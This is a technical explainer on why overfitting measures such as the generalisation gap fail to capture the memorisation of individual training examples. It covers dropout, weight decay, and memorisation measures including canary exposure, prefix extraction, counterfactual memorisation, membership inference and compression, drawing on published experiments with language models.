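# Overfitting, memorisation and the limited effect of dropout and weight decay

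## Background: training, overfitting and the two regularisers

A machine-learning model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. It memorises a training example when it stores information about that example beyond what the general pattern of the data supplies, such as a phone number from one email or the wrong label on one photograph. Researchers measure overfitting as an average over many examples, and they have several measures of memorisation for individual examples. Dropout and weight decay are two common regularisers, which are changes to training meant to improve performance on new data. Both were introduced to reduce overfitting. Whether they also prevent memorisation matters for privacy, because users can sometimes get a model to reproduce text from its training data.

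### A model that predicts the next character

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small language model that takes in a string of characters and gives a probability for every character that might come next. After "The market clos", a good model puts most of the probability on "e". The training set, the text from which the model learns, was the Penn Treebank, 5 MB of financial news. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing elements called units. The connections between units carry adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. This network has two layers of 200 units and about 600,000 weights.

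Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. At each position in the text, the loss is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. If that character was "e" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 1 bit; if the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is about 6.6 bits. The model's loss on a whole text is the average over its positions.

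The training program then lowers the loss in many small gradient steps. For each step it picks a minibatch, a random handful of training examples (often between 32 and 1,024), and works out for every weight how the loss on that batch would change if the weight moved slightly. It shifts all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Here *g* is the gradient, the slope of the batch's average loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Small models usually train for many epochs, so each sentence recurs many times, whereas large language models now mostly train for about one.

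A low loss on the training set does not guarantee a low loss on other text, so practitioners hold some text back. They track the loss on one part of it, the validation set, during training, and measure the loss on another part, the test set, once at the end.

Capacity is the amount of detail that the weights can hold. At 32 bits each, 600,000 weights take up 2.4 MB. The raw news text is 5 MB but compresses to 1.7 MB, so the size of the weights alone does not rule out a complete copy of the training set inside the model. Carlini and colleagues rounded every weight to one of 256 values, which reduced the total to 0.6 MB. The validation loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.19. A model that predicts almost as well from 0.6 MB cannot be relying on a copy of the whole text.

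### Two senses of overfitting

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) attributes overfitting to sampling noise. Any limited training set contains regularities that arose by chance, and a flexible network fits them along with the real ones. Suppose shares happened to fall more often on Tuesdays in the 5 MB of news. Fitting that coincidence would lower the training loss, but it would not improve predictions about next year's news and might make them worse. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) had already described the same problem as a mismatch between a very complex network and a training set with little information.

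Overfitting is usually measured by the generalisation gap, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, compute it as validation loss minus training loss and take a gap of zero to mean that the model does not overfit. In a narrower sense, overfitting means overtraining, which is training past the point where the validation loss stops falling.

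Carlini and colleagues plot a typical pair of loss curves, for a large language model on a small dataset. Both losses fall at first. The training loss then keeps falling for the rest of the run, while the validation loss bottoms out at epoch 16 and starts to climb. The two senses of overfitting come apart in the stretch before epoch 16, as these invented figures for a run of that shape illustrate:

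| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Between epochs 4 and 16, the gap between training and validation loss triples, so overfitting gets worse by that measure. But the model also keeps getting better at predicting new text over this period, so it is not overtrained. Whether it overfits at epoch 16 therefore depends on whether overfitting means a large gap or a rising validation loss. After epoch 16, the model overfits by both definitions, because validation loss rises while training loss falls, which also widens the gap.

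How soon a model starts to overtrain depends on the amount of data as well as on the model. The 600,000-weight model does not overtrain on the full 5 MB, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. It does overtrain on a 5% sample of the same text, where its test loss is lowest at epoch 10.

(The literature on large language models has another use for "overtrained". Han and colleagues apply it to a model that trained on 140 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, against the 20 that make the best use of a fixed computing budget. Such a model need not have a rising validation loss at all.)

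The simplest remedy for overtraining is early stopping, which means ending the run when the validation loss starts to rise. It does not close any gap between training and validation loss that has already opened.

### Dropout

Dropout disables a random part of the network at every training step. Take one layer of 200 units, where unit *j* has output *y*ⱼ. For each training example the program draws a fresh mask, a row of 200 independent zeros and ones, and multiplies the outputs by it:

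$$\tilde{y}_j = \frac{r_j}{1-p}\, y_j, \qquad r_j = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

The next layer receives the masked outputs instead of the originals. The dropout rate is *p*, and dividing by 1 − *p* keeps the average output unchanged. At a rate of 0.5, an output of 0.8 becomes 0 half the time and 1.6 the other half, which averages 0.8. After training, the network uses all its units, with no mask or rescaling.

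In PyTorch, a widely used software library, *Dropout* takes *p* as the probability of dropping a unit and scales up the remaining units during training. Srivastava and colleagues defined *p* in their 2014 paper as the probability of keeping a unit, and they multiplied the weights by *p* after training instead of rescaling during it. Both methods preserve a unit's average output, but a *p* of 0.2 removes one unit in five in PyTorch and four in five in the 2014 paper.

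The mask also changes what the network learns from an example. A dropped unit passes nothing forward and receives no gradient, so the example contributes nothing to the update of that unit's weights at that step.

Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, and in particular to prevent what they called co-adaptation, in which units learn to correct the mistakes of specific other units. Co-adapted units may fit the training set very well but fail on new data. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. The paper compares this to conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. Dropout was also meant to approximate averaging the predictions of many different networks, which nearly always helps but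 takes a lot of computation if each network has to be trained separately. A network of *n* units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights, and the full network at the end of training approximates their average.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, dropout lowered the error rate from 1.60%, the best result for a comparable network without it, to 1.35%. A far larger network reached 0.95% with dropout, a different type of unit and a cap on the size of the weights into each unit. That network had more than 65 million weights and only 60,000 training images, so one would expect it to overfit severely, but it did not need early stopping.

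### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. In its older form it is an addition to the loss. Krogh and Hertz start from an ordinary error measure *E*₀ and add a penalty on the squares of the weights, now known as the L2 penalty:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the decay. Since the slope of the penalty with respect to *w*ᵢ is λ*w*ᵢ, a plain gradient step becomes

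$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\left(\frac{\partial E_0}{\partial w_i} + \lambda w_i\right) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial E_0}{\partial w_i}$$

With weight decay, each training step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, and then applies the usual gradient update. A weight stays large only if gradients from the data keep offsetting this shrinkage. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9999, and a weight that receives no gradient from the data loses about 63% of its size in 10,000 steps.

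Simulations had already suggested that weight decay improves generalisation, and Krogh and Hertz set out to explain why. They began with a linear network that has more weights than training examples. Many different settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and the training set contains no information for choosing among them. Weight decay removes the part of the weights that the examples do not constrain, which leaves the smallest solution, and they show that this solution is the best on average.

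Their other result is that weight decay of the right strength partly prevents a network from fitting random noise in its training targets, the answers it should learn to give. For a linear network, the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the mean square of the true function's weights, so noisier targets need stronger decay. For non-linear networks the argument holds only approximately, near a good solution. Krogh and Hertz supported it with a test on NetTalk, the task of converting written English into phonemes. They trained a network of about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words, and a decay of 0.00008 clearly lowered its squared error on 1,000 other words. The share of wrong phonemes also fell, but by less.

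Language models today usually train with some version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This upsets the older recipe. If the L2 penalty sits inside the loss, Adam divides the pull of the penalty as well, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the penalty and the direct shrinking of weights, which are equivalent under plain gradient descent, are not equivalent under methods like Adam. Their solution, AdamW, takes the shrinking out of the loss and applies it separately:

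$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here *m̂* is a running average of the gradient, *v̂* is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now shrinks by the same factor, regardless of its past gradients. The aim was still to improve generalisation, and on image-recognition tasks this change lowered Adam's test error by a relative 15% compared with the L2 penalty.

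PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* uses the formula above, as do Han and colleagues, who give 0.1 as the customary λ for pretraining language models. Loshchilov and Hutter's own version leaves the base learning rate out of the shrinking factor, so values of λ from their paper do not carry over directly. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out that in the PyTorch form, the decay enters the update only through the product ηλ. Halving the learning rate with λ fixed therefore halves the shrinkage per step.

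### From overfitting to memorisation

This suggests that dropout and weight decay should reduce memorisation, because they reduce overfitting and memorisation can be seen as extreme overfitting. For example, a model that is only a lookup table of its training examples has zero training loss but is useless on anything new, so its generalisation gap is enormous.

Even specialists naturally link overfitting with memorisation. Carlini and colleagues write, in describing their loss curves, that after epoch 16 the model increasingly memorises its training labels at the expense of generalisation. Before testing any regulariser, they grant that it "might be reasonable to assume" that overtraining is the cause of unintended memorisation.

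Regulators have made the same connection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) issued an opinion on when a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous and so fall outside the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The EDPB asks national authorities to check, among many other things, for "regularisation methods to improve model generalisation and reduce overfitting" and, "crucially", for privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which in training limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise. Neither the presence nor the absence of any item on the list is conclusive.

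France's data protection authority, CNIL, links overfitting to memorisation more explicitly. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), it lists potential overfitting among the indicators that a model contains personal data, and says that rare records are both more likely to cause overfitting and the first that a model tends to memorise. CNIL also warns developers that a model without these indicators may still have memorised data.

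## How the storage of a single example is measured

The generalisation gap is an average, so it cannot show whether a model has stored a particular phone number. Measuring that requires a score for a single example. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, point out that most such scores compare the probability the model gives the example with a reference probability. The scores differ mainly in the reference, which determines whether a proverb, a correct sum or a secret counts as memorised.

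### Exposure

Exposure requires a canary, a random sequence that the tester adds to the training data. Carlini and colleagues, who devised the measure, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to their financial news and trained their small character model on the result. Any of the 10⁹ nine-digit numbers could have filled the slot. After training, they computed the model's total loss on the sentence with each of the billion numbers in turn and sorted the list from most to least probable. The canary's place in that list is its rank, and

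$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where |*R*| is the number of possible canaries. Since log₂ 10⁹ is about 29.9, a nine-digit canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it has 19.9 bits, and halfway down the list it has 1 bit. An attacker who tries the numbers in the model's order of preference needs as many guesses as the canary's rank, so each extra bit of exposure halves the work.

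In this experiment the canary had the lowest total loss, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest were near copies of it, such as 281265117 at 18.56 bits and 281265011 at 19.01.

Exposure depends on a canary's rank, not on the model's confidence in it. In the same model, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary begins with 2. Always choosing the most probable next digit would therefore have missed this canary, even though it had the highest possible exposure. A canary also scores the same 29.9 bits whether it is slightly more probable than the next candidate or a million times more probable. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports exposure and exact recovery separately.

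Low scores can easily arise by chance. A canary that the model has not stored is equally likely to be at any position in the list, so its median exposure is 1 bit and its mean is about 1.44 bits, the figure reported in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026). By the same reasoning, one unstored canary in eight scores 3 bits or more, and about one in a thousand scores 10 or more.

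The maximum also varies with the number of possible canaries. For eight words drawn from a vocabulary of 267,735, it is 144 bits. In one of Carlini and colleagues' character models, a canary made of random words reached an exposure of 60, which is twice the maximum for a nine-digit number but was still too low for them to extract it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues adapted the measure to real names and phone numbers. They ranked each true value against at most 63 others of the same type, so no score could exceed 6 bits.

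Scoring every candidate is slow, so testers usually estimate exposure. They can score a random sample and count how many candidates are at least as probable as the canary, but a sample of 1,000 cannot measure exposure much above 10 bits. For higher scores, Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the losses of the sampled candidates and extrapolated its tail. The estimate can exceed the true maximum of 29.9 bits, which is sometimes useful because it distinguishes a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead.

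Their largest test was on Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion model for email, trained on messages from millions of users. Canaries that occurred once among a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. A canary inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of about 10 bits, which ranks it in roughly the top thousandth of candidates but is well short of what extraction would need. The result depends on the canaries resembling the secrets that matter. Carlini and colleagues recommend using sequences very unlike the training text to estimate the worst case, and more ordinary ones to estimate a typical case.

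### Extraction from a prefix

An extraction test gives the model the opening of a real training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k*-token string *p* followed by *s*, and the model produces *s* from *p* when it takes the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable.

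They tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of text. Each test withheld the last 50 tokens of a passage, about 25 words, and required an exact match. Extraction rose with three things:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that the model reproduced.
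- **Repetition.** The share rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the Pile.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated passages, so they don't apply to the Pile as a whole. On a uniformly random sample, the largest model reproduced the end of a 1,000-token passage only 7% of the time.

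The effect of prompt length shows that failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it. The model's weights were the same for 50-token prompts as for 450-token prompts, so it had already stored the extra passages that the longer prompts extracted. The result also depends on how the tester generates text and what counts as a match. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) lists variants that allow any prompt, accept near matches, or draw many random continuations instead of one greedy one. Two extraction rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same choices.

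Successful extraction can mislead as well, because a model can reproduce predictable text that it never saw. To test this, Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's correct completions therefore reflect its training data.

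A short exact match is much weaker evidence of memorisation than a long one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, and 5,000 from articles that appeared after its training ended. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but it also matched 1.84% of the later passages, which it could not have memorised. The second rate is about 24% of the first. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

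Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, screen out common text without a second set of passages. They divide the probability of a continuation after its own prefix by its average probability after other prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" is likely after many sentences about a murder, so its ratio is low. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that extraction would label as memorised had ratios too low to qualify.

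Cooper and colleagues also found the opposite case, text that a model has stored but that is impractical to extract. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to every 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*. Their threshold for counting a stretch as stored was the highest probability that the model gave to any stretch of a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older sources. Stretches above this threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but stretches that the model would almost certainly reproduce within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%.

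### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation compares models that trained on an example with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example *x* as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

*S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* is that model's performance on *x*, which Zhang and colleagues measure as the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. If models correctly predict 90% of a document's tokens when they have trained on it and 30% when they have not, the document's score is 0.6.

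Leaving out one example at a time would require training a new model for every example. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models for each dataset. Each model had 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training set of about 100 models and absent from the other 300, so they could score every document with the same 400 models.

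In a collection of news articles, a press notice in capital letters scored 0.65. Articles about new stock options, generated from an automated template, scored about 0.036 because the models could learn nearly everything in them from other articles with the same template. Some badly formatted documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not learn them. A low score may therefore mean either that an example is predictable without training on it or that the model failed to learn it.

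The scores describe a training recipe, not a particular released model. The recipe here was extreme, with the models training for 60 epochs even though their validation accuracy began to fall around epoch 5.

Some estimates need less computation. Tiwari and colleagues use a ratio that requires no retraining. They compared it with counterfactual memorisation by retraining a small GPT-2 model 50 times, leaving out a different Wikipedia passage each time, and found a correlation of 0.71. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the data into random halves, train one model on each half with the same recipe, and subtract one model's log-probability for an example from the other's. A single pair of models gives a noisy score, but on average it equals the counterfactual score when log-probability is the measure of performance.

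In this construction, every example in the first half is training data for the first model and new data for the second, so the average difference between the two models' losses on these examples is the generalisation gap. Overfitting is therefore the same quantity as counterfactual memorisation averaged over all examples.

The average gap between training and test loss can differ enormously from the effect of training on a single example's loss. Suppose a model trains on a million examples and has a gap of 0.01 bits per example. Being in the training set might have lowered the loss on every example by 0.01 bits. But the gap would be the same if it had lowered the loss on a thousand secrets by 10 bits each and had no effect on the other 999,000 examples.

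### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of guessing whether a given example was in a model's training set. The simplest method labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below some cut-off. Researchers test such methods on a mixture of examples from the training set (members) and examples from outside it (non-members). They often summarise the results with the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen member as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

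A simple cut-off on the model's loss misclassifies text that is easy to predict as training text. Better methods adjust for difficulty by comparing the model's loss with a second model's loss on the same text, or with the text's size after ordinary compression. If the second model was trained on similar data without the example, the comparison comes close to measuring counterfactual memorisation.

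A high membership inference score shows that training left a detectable trace, but that trace may be too faint for the model to reproduce the text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found settings in which membership inference reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 0.5 was chance and 1 perfect, while extraction recovered nothing (*How much do language models memorize?*). F1 combines the share of flagged examples that were in the training data with the share of training examples that were flagged. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes a training sample that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting.

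*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that genuine extraction shows membership in the training data, because a model can only have memorised what it was trained on. It also notes that membership is extremely hard to infer reliably for large language models. Morris and colleagues found that inference with a simple loss cut-off gets worse as the training set grows relative to the model, which may explain the difficulty. Their fitted curve predicts chance performance at 100 or more tokens per parameter, a range that includes current large models.

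That prediction concerns the average example, and an attack that does poorly on average can still succeed on some individuals. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite Knolle and colleagues' audit of medical-imaging models, in which the attack barely beat chance overall but could tell almost perfectly whether certain patients' data had been used in training.

### Compression and the capacity of a model

A model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with 1267650600228229401496703205376 may have stored the answer or calculated it. Morris and colleagues designed their measure to distinguish these cases. The measure is based on compression. An efficient code can use a model's predictions to encode a text *x* in about −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to *x*, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits.

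The measure needs the trained model and a reference model, which stands for the general pattern of the data. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits that *x* takes with the reference alone, minus the number it takes when both models are available and the code uses whichever predicts *x* better:

$$\text{mem}_U(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} = \max\left\{0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right\}$$

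Whatever else the trained model holds about *x* counts as generalisation. If both models can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, unintended memorisation of the answer is zero.

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues ruled out generalisation by training on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. They trained GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences, for a million steps each. The models stored small sets completely, but on larger sets the total number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at around 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences.

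Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower limits, since gradient descent may not find weights that store more. Morris and colleagues warn that the figures may not carry over to other architectures or training set-ups.

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorise in total, but not whether it can memorise a particular secret. A nine-digit number takes 29.9 bits, or about eight parameters' worth of storage at this rate, so a model far too small to hold its training set can still store many such numbers.

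On real text, Morris and colleagues connect capacity with double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the model or the dataset grows. They trained models on increasing numbers of distinct web passages. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then dropped rapidly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model that can't store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which helps it predict new ones.

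When the training set contained enough distinct passages, extraction succeeded as often on unseen text as on training text, and Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining successes to generalisation. Rare passages could still be memorised, and those with the rarest words were generally memorised the most. For example, a model of 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could hold, reproduced an entire Japanese passage from a single token, although the dataset contained no duplicates.

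The accuracy of the measure depends on the reference model. For text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger dataset that included the original training set. These models were therefore also trained on the passage being measured, so anything they stored about it counts as generalisation and lowers the score.

### Where the measures disagree

The measures can rank the same strings in opposite orders. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked one frequent, one less frequent and one rare string. One criterion, similar to extraction, counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below 0.2. The frequent string met this criterion at epoch 6, the less frequent one at epoch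 10 and the rare one at epoch 12.

Counterfactual memorisation reversed the order in which the strings counted as memorised. By that criterion, a string is memorised once the model's loss on it falls below that of a model trained without it. The rare string met this criterion first and the frequent string last, because a frequent string shares most of its grammar with other strings and a model can predict it well without having seen it. Ghosh and colleagues found an exception to this reversal in another artificial language.

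More training data raised memorisation under the fixed cut-off but lowered counterfactual memorisation. A test of dropout or weight decay could likewise give different results depending on the measure.

The first version of *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (2025) rechecked 10,000 strings that earlier work had listed as memorised by Pythia-1B, a model trained on the Pile. OLMo-1B, trained on a different dataset, predicted 52.39% of them with at least 90% accuracy. Many were consecutive dates, numbered lists or software licences. However, the two datasets may overlap, so OLMo-1B may have memorised some of the same strings.

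Morris and colleagues conclude from such cases that reproducing a text does not prove memorisation. Cooper and colleagues agree that reproduction proves nothing without a baseline, but they reject the wider conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence. Their tests on Wikipedia and books provide a baseline, and many training passages exceed it by a wide margin. Their objection seems right for long passages, because models almost never reproduce long passages they have not seen.

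### A quotation, a sum and a random number

The table applies the five measures to three kinds of text. Its entries follow from the definitions, and the experiments below support several of those entries.

| Measure | Famous quotation, thousands of copies | Sum the model can compute | Random number in one training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | High, but the alternatives were never equally plausible | High, even if the sum was not in the training data | High if stored, around 1 if not |
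| Extraction | Usually succeeds | Succeeds without storage | Often fails, even if partly stored |
| Counterfactual memorisation | Near zero when one copy is left out | Near zero | High if stored |
| Membership inference | Flags the sentence, but not which documents contained it | No better than chance against other sums | Works if stored and compared with other random numbers |
| Compression | Near zero if the reference also saw it | Near zero | Up to 29.9 bits for nine digits |

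Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" with a method that searches for a short prompt leading to a chosen sentence. The same method also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, so success with it is no evidence that the model stored Gretzky's line, though it may well have. The quotation's counterfactual score is low because leaving out one copy changes little when thousands remain. The score correctly shows that no single document matters much, but a tester would have to remove every copy to find out whether the model has stored the sentence.

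Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on fictional job applications in which each applicant had a portal number, computed from details in the application by a rule that the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models learned to compute the number and had memorised almost nothing by the time validation loss reached its minimum. When the rule was too hard to learn, they linked each number to the applicant's name instead. Whether a correct answer reflects storage therefore depends on what the model can compute.

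The random number is the case closest to a real secret. Suppose that a trained model gives a nine-digit number a probability of one in a million and gives every other nine-digit number less. Its exposure is then the maximum, 29.9 bits. Greedy decoding may well still miss it, and random sampling would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of producing it. A model that had never seen the number would give it a probability of around one in a billion. The thousandfold difference is about 10 bits of unintended memorisation, and the same amount of counterfactual memorisation if the tester uses log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' version of counterfactual memorisation might record nothing, because it counts only tokens that the model ranks as most probable. A simple loss cut-off could also miss the number, because 20 bits is a high loss for nine characters and is low only compared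 with the 30 bits of other random numbers.

In extraction experiments, Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that their models rarely reproduced text that occurred only once. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated the structural complexity of passages and found that, among those with fewer than ten copies, GPT-Neo models reproduced the more complex ones less often. More sensitive measures do detect memorisation of such text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave some of the applicants in their data a random four-digit "favourite number" that appeared nowhere in the application, so a model could learn it only by memorising it. After several passes over the data, their scores distinguished these numbers from unseen ones almost perfectly in nearly every run.

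## Memorisation without overfitting, and overfitting without stored examples

A language model can memorise a secret from its training data while its validation loss is still falling. A model can also overfit badly without being able to reproduce any training example. Both are possible because the generalisation gap is, to a close approximation, only the average of all the training examples' counterfactual memorisation scores.

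### The generalisation gap as an average

Take a training set *S* of *n* examples *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, drawn independently from the same source. Write *A*(*S*) for the model that results from training on *S*, and *S*∖*i* for the training set without example *i*. If performance is measured by the loss ℓ, the counterfactual memorisation of example *i* is the amount by which leaving it out raises the loss on it:

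$$\text{mem}_i = \ell\big(A(S_{\setminus i}), z_i\big) - \ell\big(A(S), z_i\big)$$

Now average this over all *n* examples, and over many random draws of the training set. The second term becomes the average training loss. In the first term, the model has never trained on *z*ᵢ, and *z*ᵢ comes from the same source as everything else, so for this model *z*ᵢ is simply a piece of new data. The first term therefore becomes the average test loss of a model trained on *n* − 1 examples:

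$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{mem}_i\right] = L_{\text{test}}(n-1) - L_{\text{train}}(n)$$

The generalisation gap uses *L*test(*n*) instead of *L*test(*n* − 1). The two differ by the benefit of one extra training example, which is tiny when *n* is large.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved this for classification error and put the discrepancy at typically less than 1/*n*. (The lemma prints its two error terms in the wrong order, which would make average memorisation negative.) Feldman infers that a large gap indicates many memorised labels, and vice versa. The first inference holds for classification error because no score can exceed 1, so a gap of 0.2 requires at least a fifth of the labels to have positive scores. Logarithmic loss has no such ceiling, so a few examples with enormous scores could account for the whole gap.

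The result holds only if the test data come from the same source as the training data, and the gap and the memorisation scores use the same loss. It holds on average over training sets, so a single run will deviate from it. Scores can be negative, when training on an example makes the model worse at it, and negative scores can cancel positive ones.

The gap that measures overfitting is thus an average, whereas memorisation concerns the individual values in it. In the small character model from *The Secret Sharer*, one memorised canary barely changes that average. Completely memorising a nine-digit canary lowers the loss on it by about 30 bits, which, spread over 5 million characters of training text, changes the average loss by 0.000006 bits per character. Rounding the model's weights to 256 values changed its validation loss by 0.01, more than a thousand times as much. Conversely, a gap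 of 0.01 bits per character, too small to cause concern, adds up to 50,000 bits over the whole text, enough for more than 1,600 nine-digit numbers.

Individual scores can also be large when the gap is negligible and no canary has been inserted. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) trained variational autoencoders, networks that learn a probability distribution over images. They split the training images into ten parts, trained on nine parts at a time and repeated the procedure ten times. Each image's score was its counterfactual memorisation, measured in natural log-probability.

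On handwritten digits, a learning rate of 0.001 produced a clear gap between training and test loss, which disappeared at 0.0001. The memorisation scores also fell at the lower rate, but the largest was still about 80. The image with that score had a log-probability of about −178 under models that had not trained on it and about −97 under models that had. Since −97 was roughly the average for other images of the same digit, training on the image had turned it from an extreme outlier into a typical example.

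In the run with the higher learning rate, the top scores were already large before the gap appeared, and van den Burg and Williams conclude that early stopping would not fully prevent memorisation. Their score averages probabilities over models before taking the logarithm, so its mean does not exactly equal the gap, but this does not affect the comparison of timing.

Many of the highly memorised images were not unusual, so a developer could not remove them all by filtering out outliers. In a model of celebrity faces, more than half of the images with the top 5% of memorisation scores had ordinary probabilities once they were in the training set. In another collection, some of the most memorised images looked no odder than the least memorised ones.

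Several older papers simply defined memorisation as the generalisation gap, a definition that *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, calls dated.

### Secrets stored at the lowest validation loss

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model can store a secret without being overtrained. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to the 5 MB of financial news and trained the 600,000-parameter model until its validation loss reached its minimum. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-" and took the most probable next character each time, it produced the rest of the number. In repeated experiments, the model always completed the number from its first two to four digits. The chance of guessing even five digits correctly is one in 100,000.

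They also followed a nine-digit canary through training. For one run they used 10% of the text, placed the canary near the beginning and kept the order fixed, so that it appeared at the same point in every epoch. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary's batch, then fluctuated and tended to fall during the other batches. It was 3 bits after one epoch and 8 after three. An exposure of 3 bits is weak evidence of memorisation, since one in eight unstored canaries scores that high by chance, while only about one in 256 reaches 8.

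A second run used the 5% sample, on which the model overtrains after epoch 10. Exposure climbed steeply until that epoch and did not rise again. The estimate was slightly lower at epoch 40 than at epoch 10, but this made no practical difference because the canary ranked first among all billion candidates throughout this period. Stopping at the best test loss would have left the canary at its highest exposure.

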